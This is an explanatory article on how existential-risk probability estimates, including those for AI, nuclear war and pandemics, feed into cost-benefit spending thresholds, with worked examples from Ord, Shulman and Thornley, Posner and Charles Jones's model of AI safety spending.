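# How existential risk estimates set spending limits and decide whether interventions help or harm

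## What does an existential risk estimate say, and what is it used to decide?

An existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, either by killing everyone or by leaving the survivors in permanent collapse or oppression. The possible causes usually cited are nuclear war, pandemics (especially engineered ones), climate change, asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions and advanced artificial intelligence. No such catastrophe has ever happened, so nobody can calculate its frequency from past cases. Governments, foundations and researchers still have to choose how much to put into preventing each kind, and many use probability estimates to decide. Most of these estimates are degrees of belief, either one person's considered judgment or the median of a group's judgments.

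People use existential risk estimates particularly to decide how much it is worth spending to reduce a risk and whether an action lowers or raises the total risk. To use an estimate for either decision, they need to know which outcome it refers to, what period it covers, and what assumptions it depends on.

### Outcome, horizon and condition

Extinction, the death of every human being, is the narrowest outcome commonly estimated. Existential catastrophe also includes permanent collapse and permanent oppression. A global catastrophe kills a large part of humanity, whether or not the rest recover, and forecasters usually set a threshold for the share killed. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), set it at over a tenth of humanity within five years.

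A risk estimate can change enormously depending on which outcome it covers. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 0.1%, but the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%. The gap arises because Ord expects most such wars to leave humanity's long-term potential intact; on these numbers, about one in fifty would destroy it. The 5% figure is the better starting point for someone concerned about hundreds of millions of deaths, and the 0.1% figure for someone concerned about the whole future of the species.

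Then there is the horizon. Ord's figure for all existential risks together is one in six, or about 17%, for the hundred years to 2120. To turn that into a figure for a decade, start from the 83% chance of getting through the century. If every decade is equally dangerous, 83% is the product of ten equal chances of survival, each of them the tenth root of 0.83, or about 98.15%. The risk is therefore about 1.85% a decade, and by the same method about 0.19% a year. (Dividing 17 by ten gives 1.7%, which is close here but goes badly wrong for large risks.)

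Risk estimates listed side by side may cover different lengths of time, which is easy to miss. Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war covers a century. One model of full-scale nuclear war, by the researcher David Denkenberger, yields a loss of about 0.29% of humanity's long-term potential a year, which compounds to about 25% over a century.

Journalists also misstate the period an estimate covers. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". A few lines later, the same article describes this as the chance of destruction by 2030, a period less than half as long.

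Spreading a risk evenly over the years suits only some dangers. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. For example, each year that large nuclear arsenals stand ready brings its own chance of war. A transition risk, also called a step risk, comes once, during an event such as the launch of superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all fields). With an invented state risk of 0.1% a year and an invented transition risk of 10%, waiting twenty years for the transition instead of ten adds about one percentage point of state risk. The transition risk stays at 10% unless people use the extra years to make the transition safer. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to compound the Anthropic researcher's 10% a decade into 65% a century. If most of the danger lies in the first few years of superintelligence, the later decades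 carry much less of it.

Estimates can also be conditional, giving the chance that something happens if something else is true, or unconditional, giving the chance all things considered. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI. The median expert put it at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% by the same dates if progress is rapid. A forecaster who accepted both medians for 2100 and considered slow and rapid progress equally likely would arrive at an unconditional estimate of 6%. This weighting is invented for illustration and ignores the possibilities between slow and rapid progress.

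People often leave out the conditions when they quote a risk estimate. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) reports two estimates of the risk of human extinction. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% with no stated time limit, while Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams could still be the more hopeful of the two, depending on how likely he thinks a slowdown is.

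### Ord's table and Aird's database

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) remain a common starting point, although they are more than six years old. The table below also gives them in basis points. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, and it is the usual unit for reductions in existential risk because most projects can, at best, change the total by very small amounts.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate, 2020 to 2120 | In basis points |
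|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | about 333 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | about 333 |
| Other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | 200 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| All natural risks, such as eruptions and asteroids | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
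| Total | 1 in 6 | about 1,667 |

The rows add up to about 19%, a little more than the total, partly because of rounding and partly because the chances overlap, since humanity can lose its future only once. Ord warns against reading much precision into these estimates and aims only for the right order of magnitude.

Two features of the table matter for calculations that use its numbers. First, the one in ten is for "unaligned" AI, which is roughly AI whose goals differ from those of the people it is supposed to serve. Ord has no separate row for people who deliberately use AI to catastrophic ends, and it is unclear whether the one in ten includes them. Second, Ord's figures are his best guesses after allowing for how he expects humanity to respond. He writes that they would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. He compares the situation to Russian roulette with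 two bullets in the gun, one of which he expects people to remove in time. Taken literally, that would put the business-as-usual risk at about one in three.

Other researchers make the opposite assumption. In *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, Rowe and Beard (2018) interpret each estimate they review as assuming that people's commitment to prevention stays about the same as when the estimate was made, unless its author states otherwise. An analyst who treats Ord's figure as the risk without further effort, and then subtracts the benefit of that effort, may count the effort twice.

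Michael Aird, then a researcher at Convergence Analysis, worried that people would look only at Ord's table. He had seen this happen with an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, in which apparently 13 respondents gave a median probability of 19% for human extinction before 2100. People were still citing that figure twelve years later, and Aird believed it had played a part in his own choice of career. In *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020), posted under the name MichaelA, he argued that the shortage of estimates left people with little information for choosing among risks and made them anchor on the few numbers they had seen. So he collected every estimate he could find, hoping that readers who saw many estimates would rely less on any one of them.

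The AI estimates in Aird's spreadsheet (2020) range from James Fodor's 0.05%, for one pathway to catastrophe, to Buck Shlegeris's 50%. The AI researcher Paul Christiano says he made up his own figure of 10%. Aird keeps most conditional estimates on a separate sheet. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), whose researchers compiled an earlier collection that Aird drew on, makes a related distinction in *Databases of existential risk estimates*. Its own list concentrated on hazards, meaning events that could do existential harm. Whether a hazard does that harm also depends on how vulnerable and exposed people are, and conditional estimates capture some of that. CSER advises checking how estimates interact before combining them.

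### What AI researchers answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest sets of answers about AI risk, from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One group gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median was 5%. Another group gave the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. The second question covers only some of the ways AI could cause that outcome, so its answer should not be higher than the first. At least some of the difference therefore comes from the wording or the makeup of the two groups.

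A median leaves out most of the disagreement among respondents. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reexamined the 1,321 answers to the broader question and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%, and the mean was 16.2%. Kauk also asked 241 language models the question. Their median was 10%, and their answers were much closer together. The models' agreement is poor evidence of a consensus because they were trained on human writing, probably including the published surveys.

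Newer figures from the same series of surveys are hard to find. In October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the results of a 2024 round as coming soon, and Kauk, writing in November 2026, used the 2023 answers. More recent surveys mostly cover other questions. Karanam, a member of a University College London team that surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, answers no in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* In November 2026 *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That preference is compatible with almost any estimate of extinction risk, since someone who puts the risk at 2% may want to stop and someone who puts it at 20% may want to continue because of the benefits.

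Estimates also depend on who is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 exercise in which AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100 and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record at predicting events) gave 0.38%. In February 2026, leaders in AI safety gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment.

Estimates also depend on what "catastrophic" means. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk carry at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of a global catastrophe from AI by 2030 at 1%, even with rapid progress. MIT's list includes fraud and loss of privacy, so its experts were very probably thinking of much smaller harms than the deaths of a tenth of humanity. A lower threshold can produce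 a much higher estimate. The Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050.

### From a probability to a decision

How accurate an estimate must be depends on its use. Rowe and Beard, in a working paper that became a 2020 journal article with James Fox, distinguish three uses. Prediction requires an accurate probability, for example to weigh the expected costs and benefits of a measure. Prioritising only requires knowing which catastrophes are more likely than others. For coordination, even a rough figure or an upper bound may do if enough people accept it as a basis for working together. An estimate made for one use may not suit another. For example, a figure chosen to draw attention to a problem may be quite unfit for setting a budget.

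Rowe and Beard cite an estimate, made with 90% confidence, that the yearly probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia lies between 0.001% and 7%. They argue that an upper bound of 7% a year is itself a reason to pay attention. Officials may instead conclude from so wide a range that the risk is unknown and can be left out of the budget.

Deciding how much to spend is a job for prediction, but the probability it calls for is a change. The spending threshold, the most that is worth paying, equals the value of avoiding the catastrophe multiplied by the absolute risk reduction, which is the fall in its probability in percentage points. Suppose a government values avoiding some catastrophe at $100 trillion and a programme would cut its probability from 10% to 9.9% (all invented numbers):

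$100 trillion × (10% − 9.9%) = $100 billion.

A cut from 1% to 0.9% would justify the same sum, and a 10% risk that nobody can reduce would justify no spending. The level of the risk matters indirectly, because it limits how large the reduction can be. On Ord's figures, the limit for nuclear war is ten basis points. The level also matters when people know a programme's effect only as a fraction of the risk. A programme that removes a hundredth of the risk would cut ten basis points from Ord's estimate for AI, but only a tenth of a basis point from his estimate for nuclear war.

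The sign of an action is a different matter, because many actions lower one risk and raise another. A developer might hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, so as to get there before someone who would use it to catastrophic ends. The hurry may leave less time for safety work and so make an accidental catastrophe more likely. If racing cuts the risk from unwelcome use from 5% to 4% and raises the risk of accident from 6% to 8% (invented numbers again, and treating the two risks as simply additive), then:

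−1 percentage point + 2 percentage points = +1 percentage point.

The race is harmful, which even an accurate estimate of only one of the two risks could not have shown. The verdict depends on how much the race changes each risk, so knowing that accidents are the more likely catastrophe to begin with is not enough. But the developer can use a rougher comparison than the government can. Racing is harmful if it adds more risk than it removes, whether by one point or three, whereas a treasury choosing between spending $10 billion and $100 billion has to know the risk reduction to within a factor of ten.

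## When does it pay a government to reduce a catastrophic risk?

Governments already pay to reduce the risk of death. Before a transport department straightens a dangerous road, its economists compare the cost with the value of the lives the work should save. Governments can use the same method, cost-benefit analysis, to assess spending on reducing the risk of a global catastrophe, although a catastrophe would kill far more people and its probability is far less certain.

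### The price of a small risk

Economists compare deaths with dollars using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people will pay for small cuts in their own risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. As a made-up example, suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the VSL is $10 million, although nobody has put a price on any particular person's life.

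Economists estimate what people will pay to reduce their risk of death by surveying them or observing their choices, such as how much they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. US agencies rely mainly on wage data, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and real incomes have risen.

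Economists also discount future benefits, counting them for less the later they arrive, partly because money spent now could have earned a return elsewhere. The rate has become a political matter in the United States. In 2003 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to use rates of 3% and 7% a year when they assess regulations, and in 2023 it switched to 2%. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the office withdrew the newer guidance in February 2025 and reinstated the old. Two months later its director also brought back the 1992 guidance for federal programmes, which has a standard rate of 7% (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). A rate of 7% cuts the value of a benefit ten years away by about half, while a rate of 2% cuts it by 18%.

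With deaths as the loss to be avoided, the spending threshold becomes:

spending threshold = absolute risk reduction × lives at stake × value per life ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years until the benefit arrives. "Lives at stake" means the number of citizens who would die if the catastrophe happened.

### A $400 billion programme

Shulman and Thornley apply this reasoning to the United States in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025). They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than the tenth of humanity that the Forecasting Research Institute uses.

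Shulman and Thornley begin with Ord's figures for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. The chance of at least one is therefore 17%, or 1.85% a decade if the danger is constant. (Ord's total for existential risk is about the same only by coincidence, since it includes other dangers and counts nuclear war at only 0.1%.) The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so a catastrophe that kills 5 billion would kill at least five-ninths of them. Each American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one within the decade, which Shulman and Thornley put at roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

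Some of these steps tend to raise the sum. Ord's 10% for AI can include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their fate. The 5% for nuclear war belongs in the sum only if such a war would kill 5 billion people. Shulman expects fewer deaths than the estimate behind that assumption, though still billions. But Ord's 3% for engineered pandemics leaves out those that kill billions if humanity later recovers.

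Next comes a list of things the US government could buy, with their costs over ten years:

| Part of the programme | Cost |
|---|---|
| The Biden administration's 2023 pandemic plan, extended from five years to ten | $176.4 billion |
| A Nucleic Acid Observatory, to watch waterways and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
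| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

Shulman and Thornley round the total up to $400 billion and suppose that the programme would cut the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Five-ninths of that is about 0.055 points off each American's risk of death. The rest is multiplication:

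0.055% × 330 million Americans = 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion

So the programme passes, and the inputs other than the 0.1 points are mostly cautious. The $7 million is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, when its main figure was $11.8 million. The calculation also assumes that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end of the decade. It leaves out foreigners' lives and any smaller catastrophes that the programme might prevent. About 80% of the American life-years saved would go to people alive today. Their share is worth $517 billion, so the programme passes even if the government ignores everyone not yet born.

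The spending would break even at a risk reduction of about 0.06 percentage points ($400 billion ÷ $646 billion × 0.1). The next table shows how this changes with other official inputs, keeping the cost at $400 billion.

| Value per life | Discount rate | Value of a 0.1-point cut | Break-even cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | 0.062 points |
| $11.8 million | 7% | $1.09 trillion | 0.037 points |
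| $11.8 million | 3% | $1.59 trillion | 0.025 points |
| $14.2 million | 3% | $1.92 trillion | 0.021 points |

Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction than 0.1. With the $11.8 million value and a 3% rate, the benefits would then be about $8 trillion, over twenty times the cost.

### Where does the 0.1 come from?

Ord's estimates do not affect the $646 billion figure, which depends on the 0.1-point cut in risk and would be the same if the risk this decade were 1.85% or 18.5%. But the level of risk limits how large the cut can be. If the chance of a global catastrophe this decade were below 0.06%, even a programme that eliminated the risk would not be worth $400 billion on the cautious inputs.

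The argument's weakest premise is therefore that the programme would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Wage data can support a value per life, but nobody has comparable data on how much an observatory for pathogens lowers the chance that 5 billion people die. Shulman and Thornley admit that they lack the space for a full defence. Instead, they ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours in 2025, which differ in whatever we are uncertain about. Each possibility occurs in a share of the worlds equal to its probability given the evidence. If the evidence gives a Democrat a 55% chance of winning the next presidential election, for example, a Democrat wins in 55% of the worlds. Shulman and Thornley claim that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one world in a thousand, and they call this "a low bar".

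But "one world in a thousand" is the same as 0.1 percentage points. It sounds modest because most of the thousand worlds would not have a catastrophe anyway. On Ord's figures, only 18 or 19 would have one this decade, and the programme has to prevent one of those catastrophes after subtracting any it causes, since some measures could backfire. (Shulman and Thornley note that experts disagree about the likely effects of the nuclear measures.) That means removing about a twentieth of the risk, which is quite believable for a programme of this size. The preferred figure of 0.5 points is more ambitious, since it means removing over a quarter. For someone who thinks that only two worlds in a thousand face a catastrophe this decade (an invented estimate), even 0.1 points would mean halving the risk. So the level of risk does matter to the argument, as a check on whether the assumed reduction is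 plausible.

The pandemic measures, which make up about 94% of the itemised cost, are easier to justify. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so the yearly risk is about 1%. Cutting it by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, and the measures cost about $30 billion a year. This calculation assumes that the measures would prevent a fifth of pandemics as bad as COVID-19, which Shulman and Thornley consider easily achievable, but it doesn't rely on an estimate for an unprecedented event. If ordinary pandemics are the only benefit counted, the measures are worth only about $2 billion a year more than they cost.

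### Posner's backwards sum

Richard Posner, a US appeals judge, had already applied cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes in *Catastrophe* (2004), but he focused on the level of the risk. *The Big One* (Parson 2007) explains his method, which Posner called inverse cost-benefit analysis. Posner divided the amount spent each year on a danger by the loss the danger would cause, and took the result as the yearly probability that would justify the spending. If the best estimate of the true probability is much higher, the government should spend more.

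Spending on asteroids was about $4 million a year. Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion by counting 6 billion deaths, doubling that to allow for future lives not lived, and valuing each life at $50,000. The spending would equal the expected loss if the probability of extinction were about 1 in 150 million a year, which is not far from actual estimates for an asteroid large enough to cause it. For a smaller asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, however, Posner used $2 million a life, which put the loss at $3 quadrillion. These figures make losing a quarter of humanity five times worse than losing all of it. This happens because Posner values a life at far less when the probability of death is under one in a million. Parson finds none of the reasons given for this rule persuasive.

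Parson also objects that the method compares total spending with total risk, when the decision depends on how much risk an extra dollar would remove. For example, if a cheap measure can eliminate a danger, the right amount to spend may be far below the expected loss.

Shulman and Thornley avoid this mistake for their programme as a whole, because they estimate how much it would reduce the risk. But they give only one estimate for the whole bundle, which can be worth its cost even if some of its parts are not. If a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself by cutting the risk by about 0.0015 points. That is a very easy test to pass on Ord's figures. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 comes to about 0.05% a decade if spread evenly, and the AI money would need to remove only a thirtieth of that. The observatory,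 at $122 billion, would need to cut the risk by about 0.019 points, more than ten times as much.

One measure can also reduce the benefit of another. In an example with made-up numbers, Shulman and Thornley suppose that an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade. If it does, it has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and an observatory would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, but the second one adopted would remove only 0.25. A treasury that assessed them separately and approved both would expect to remove 1 point but would remove only 0.75. To find the right total budget, it would have to know how the risk falls as spending rises, which the economist Charles Jones tries to model for AI.

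### Does the method stretch this far?

VSL is estimated from people's choices about tiny risks, so it may not apply to large ones. According to Parson, standard models of choice give a constant value per life only for risks below about 1 in 1,000. The programme is within that limit because it cuts each American's risk by about 1 in 1,800, but a programme that removed the whole 1% risk would exceed it. At $7 million per life, the formula would justify spending $70,000 for every American, including children, and many families could not pay that however seriously they took the risk.

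*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a society facing several catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if averting each one would pass a cost-benefit test by itself. Money spent on the first leaves people poorer when they consider the second, and removing one danger changes how much they mind the others. For example, the American Economic Association notes that a plan to protect power grids might change how people feel about paying for asteroid defence. The $400 billion programme costs about $1,200 per American over ten years, which is probably small enough for the simple method to be a fair approximation. But repeating the calculation for ten such programmes and adding up the results would be a mistake.

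The same cut in global risk is also worth much more to a large, rich country than to a small or poor one. A hypothetical country with a fifth of America's population and a fifth of its value per life would get a twenty-fifth of the benefit, about $26 billion, which is too little to justify buying the programme alone. Shulman and Thornley answer that countries can share the cost. A measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 points is too expensive for the United States on the cautious inputs, but could be worthwhile for a coalition. Such coalitions are hard to form, though, because every country would gain from the lower risk whether or not it paid.

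### Counting future generations

The discussion so far leaves out most of what makes extinction different from other disasters. Longtermists, who particularly care about making humanity's long-term future go well, often argue that the greatest loss would be all the people who never get to live. Matheny (2007) makes this case in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* and, as an example, estimates the cost-effectiveness of preventing extinction-level asteroid impacts.

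Including those people greatly raises the amount worth spending. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) reports a calculation that values every present and future life at $50,000 and puts the cost of extinction at $150 quintillion, which implies 3 quadrillion lives. This would justify spending up to $750 trillion a year on asteroid defence, more than nine times the value of the world economy. By contrast, Matheny also calculated that ordinary values per life would justify $16 billion to $32 billion a year if humanity were going to die out within a generation anyway.

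Shulman and Thornley accept calculations of that second kind. They object when longtermists count future generations to show that a measure has a low cost per life saved, and then tell a government to fund it because that cost is below the usual threshold of several million dollars. They cite Matheny as an example. A hypothetical shelter programme that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation if we count only the 8 billion people now alive. That is $125 million per life, far above the threshold. If we count 3 quadrillion future people, it would save 3 billion lives at about $333 each, far below the threshold. But the threshold is based on what living people pay to protect themselves. They have never offered to pay at that rate for people who might exist in a million years, and a government that funded everything on this basis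 would soon spend more than most of its citizens would accept.

Shulman and Thornley reject a "strong longtermist policy", which treats the loss of all future generations as so bad that it outweighs almost everything else. A government that followed it might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or keep colonies of people underground, permanently cut off from the world and trained to rebuild civilisation. It would raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to fund this. Shulman and Thornley argue that no democratic government could adopt such a policy and keep it, and that imposing it would be wrong anyway.

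Shulman and Thornley think longtermists would lose little by settling for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the best measures against AI and pandemic risks already pass it and each further dollar buys less safety. This is plausible while governments spend so little, but Shulman and Thornley never estimate how much risk would remain. Their claim also depends on the same uncertain estimates of risk reduction as their main calculation. If the observatory failed the cost-benefit test, for example, the gap between longtermist policy and policy based on cost-benefit analysis would be wider than they suggest.

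Longtermists could still get more spending if governments counted altruistic willingness to pay, as Shulman and Thornley propose. This is what people would pay for causes that do not benefit them. In one precedent, the US Department of Justice counted what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If longtermists persuaded Americans to give an average of $5 a year for the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could start again. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should, in return, commit to not lobbying for anything beyond what citizens are willing to pay for.

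That is a lot to give up, and there are other options besides ordinary cost-benefit analysis and underground colonies. Someone can believe that extinction is much worse than the deaths it involves and still think there are limits to what a state may demand of the living. Elected leaders sometimes act on moral grounds before most voters agree, and people often admire them for it later. However, a treasury can't use a view like this to work out how much to pay for a basis point of risk reduction, as it can with cost-benefit analysis (about $65 billion on the cautious inputs).

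Shulman and Thornley also support their case by pointing out that US agencies already use cost-benefit analysis. Executive orders have required it for major regulations since the Reagan administration, and courts have struck down rules when agencies gave its results too little weight. But most of the $400 billion programme is spending, which Congress has to approve, and in 2022 Congress cut $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention from a bill. Even regulators do not always count the lives they could save. Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reports that the Environmental Protection Agency will stop putting a money value on better health when it sets air pollution limits.

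## What share of national income should go to reducing AI risk?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much of its income a country should give up to make extinction from AI less likely. He assumes that companies will develop advanced AI; an earlier paper of his asks whether they should. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time, he calculates that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year until then, even if people care only about their own lives. That figure appears to rest on a mistake about units, and correcting it reduces the best budget at a 1% risk to zero. At a risk of 5% or 10%, the best budget in the corrected model is still enormous.

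### One person's choice

The model has one representative person, who divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of the period there is a single risk of extinction, δ(x), which falls as spending rises. Survivors enjoy the rest of their lives, which are worth V. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the satisfaction that consumption brings, and β discounts the future. One more dollar for safety costs the satisfaction it would have bought, u′(c). In return, the risk falls slightly, and that fall is worth more the more the person values the life ahead. At the best budget the cost and the gain are equal:

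u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

(The minus sign is there because δ′, the change in risk per extra dollar, is negative.) Multiplying both sides by x and dividing them by c × u′(c) leaves x/c on the left. This is the same as s/(1 − s), where s is the share of income that goes to safety. The right-hand side splits into three factors:

s/(1 − s) = elasticity of risk to spending × risk × value of remaining life in years of consumption.

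The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones considers 0.01 a plausible minimum, which means that 1% more spending would cut a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. For the value of remaining life, he divides the usual $10 million by yearly consumption of $56,000 per American and gets about 180. So the quick estimate is

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP.

The 0.01 is a guess. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who discussed the paper at a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, puts two question marks over it in his slides (Lashkari, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*). The elasticity also depends on how much people already spend, since adding 1% to a tiny budget buys almost nothing. To get a proper answer, Jones needs a curve showing how the risk falls as spending rises.

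### The curve and its results

Jones builds the curve from the parameters below. The last column gives the ranges he uses later for simulations.

| Parameter | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no safety spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of that risk that money can remove (φ) | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Effectiveness: share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove (ξ) | 50% | 0% to 99% |
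| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Length of the dangerous period (T) | 10 years | 5 to 20 years |

If people spend a share x of GDP every year, the remaining risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−ax), where a = −T × ln(1 − ξ).

With the baseline values, a is 6.93. Half of the 1% risk cannot be reduced, and each full year's worth of GDP spent halves what remains of the other half. Spending the first year's worth lowers the total risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending the second lowers it to 0.625%.

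Jones then lowers the value of life from 180 years of consumption to about 122, because a 40-year-old will have only 30 of 40 remaining years left when the danger arrives, and because he discounts the future by 1% a year. He also assumes that people mind each lost dollar more as they get poorer. The best budget then solves

e^(6.93x) = 6.93 × 0.5 × 1% × 122 × (1 − x)².

Both sides come to about 3 when x is 0.158, which gives the 15.8%. Jones also changes the inputs one at a time:

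| Case | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| One year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| One year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
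| Dangerous period of 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Dangerous period of 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Modest concern for future people | 29.5% | 0.56% |

In the last case, people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. Jones values each of those lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, so the total value at stake triples.

The best budget falls from 15.8% to 12.5% of GDP a year when safety spending becomes more effective, because at 80% effectiveness, 12.5% already removes 87% of the removable risk, leaving little for further spending to remove. The best budget is also smaller when spending is much less effective than the baseline, because each dollar achieves so little. It is largest between these cases, where spending works but a lot of it is needed.

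### When should people spend nothing?

Spending nothing is best if even the first dollar costs more than it gains. With x at zero, the left side of the equation for the best budget is 1, so the condition is

a × φ × δ₀ × (value of life in years of consumption) < 1.

Jones simplifies this by replacing a with ξ × T, which is 5 on the baseline values. He multiplies it by 0.6 because people would pay about 60% of a year's income to eliminate the removable half of the risk. The product is 3, so the first dollar spent yields $3 of benefit. The product falls in proportion to the initial risk. Under this approximation, it reaches 1, the break-even point, when that risk is about a third of 1%.

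The approximation is poor at 50% effectiveness, though, because the exact value of a is 6.93 rather than 5. The exact product is about 4.2, and the break-even risk is about 0.24%. Just above that point, the recommended budget rises steeply, reaching 2.7% of GDP a year at a risk of 0.3% under the exact equation. So a forecaster who raised their risk estimate from 0.2% to 0.3%, a change too small for most surveys to detect, would go from recommending no spending to recommending over $800 billion a year for the United States.

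### Ten million simulations

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones draws them at random from the ranges above and solves the model 10 million times. The best budget averages 8.1% of GDP a year. It is zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. If the initial risk can be as high as 10% instead of 2%, the average rises to 20.7% and the share of runs with a zero budget falls to 12.8%.

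All the distributions are uniform, so every value in a range is equally likely. This is a strong assumption because it makes spending a year's GDP just as likely to remove 90% to 95% of the removable risk as 0% to 5%. It also gives initial risks below 0.2% only a tenth of the probability. Someone unsure of the order of magnitude might instead spread the probability evenly over factors of ten, from 0.002% to 2% (an invented range). Two-thirds of the probability would then lie below 0.2%, and far more of the runs would give zero. On the other hand, the main simulations exclude any risk above 2%, although the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

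The 8.1% average is also not a budget anyone should adopt as it stands, because each run finds the best spending for someone who knows the true inputs. A government has to choose one budget without knowing them, and that budget could be higher or lower than 8.1%.

### A mistake about units

The baseline result is inconsistent with Jones's own calculation that people would pay at most 60% of one year's income to remove all the removable risk. Spending 15.8% a year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's income and removes only two-thirds of that risk, so people would be paying more for part of the benefit than they would pay for all of it.

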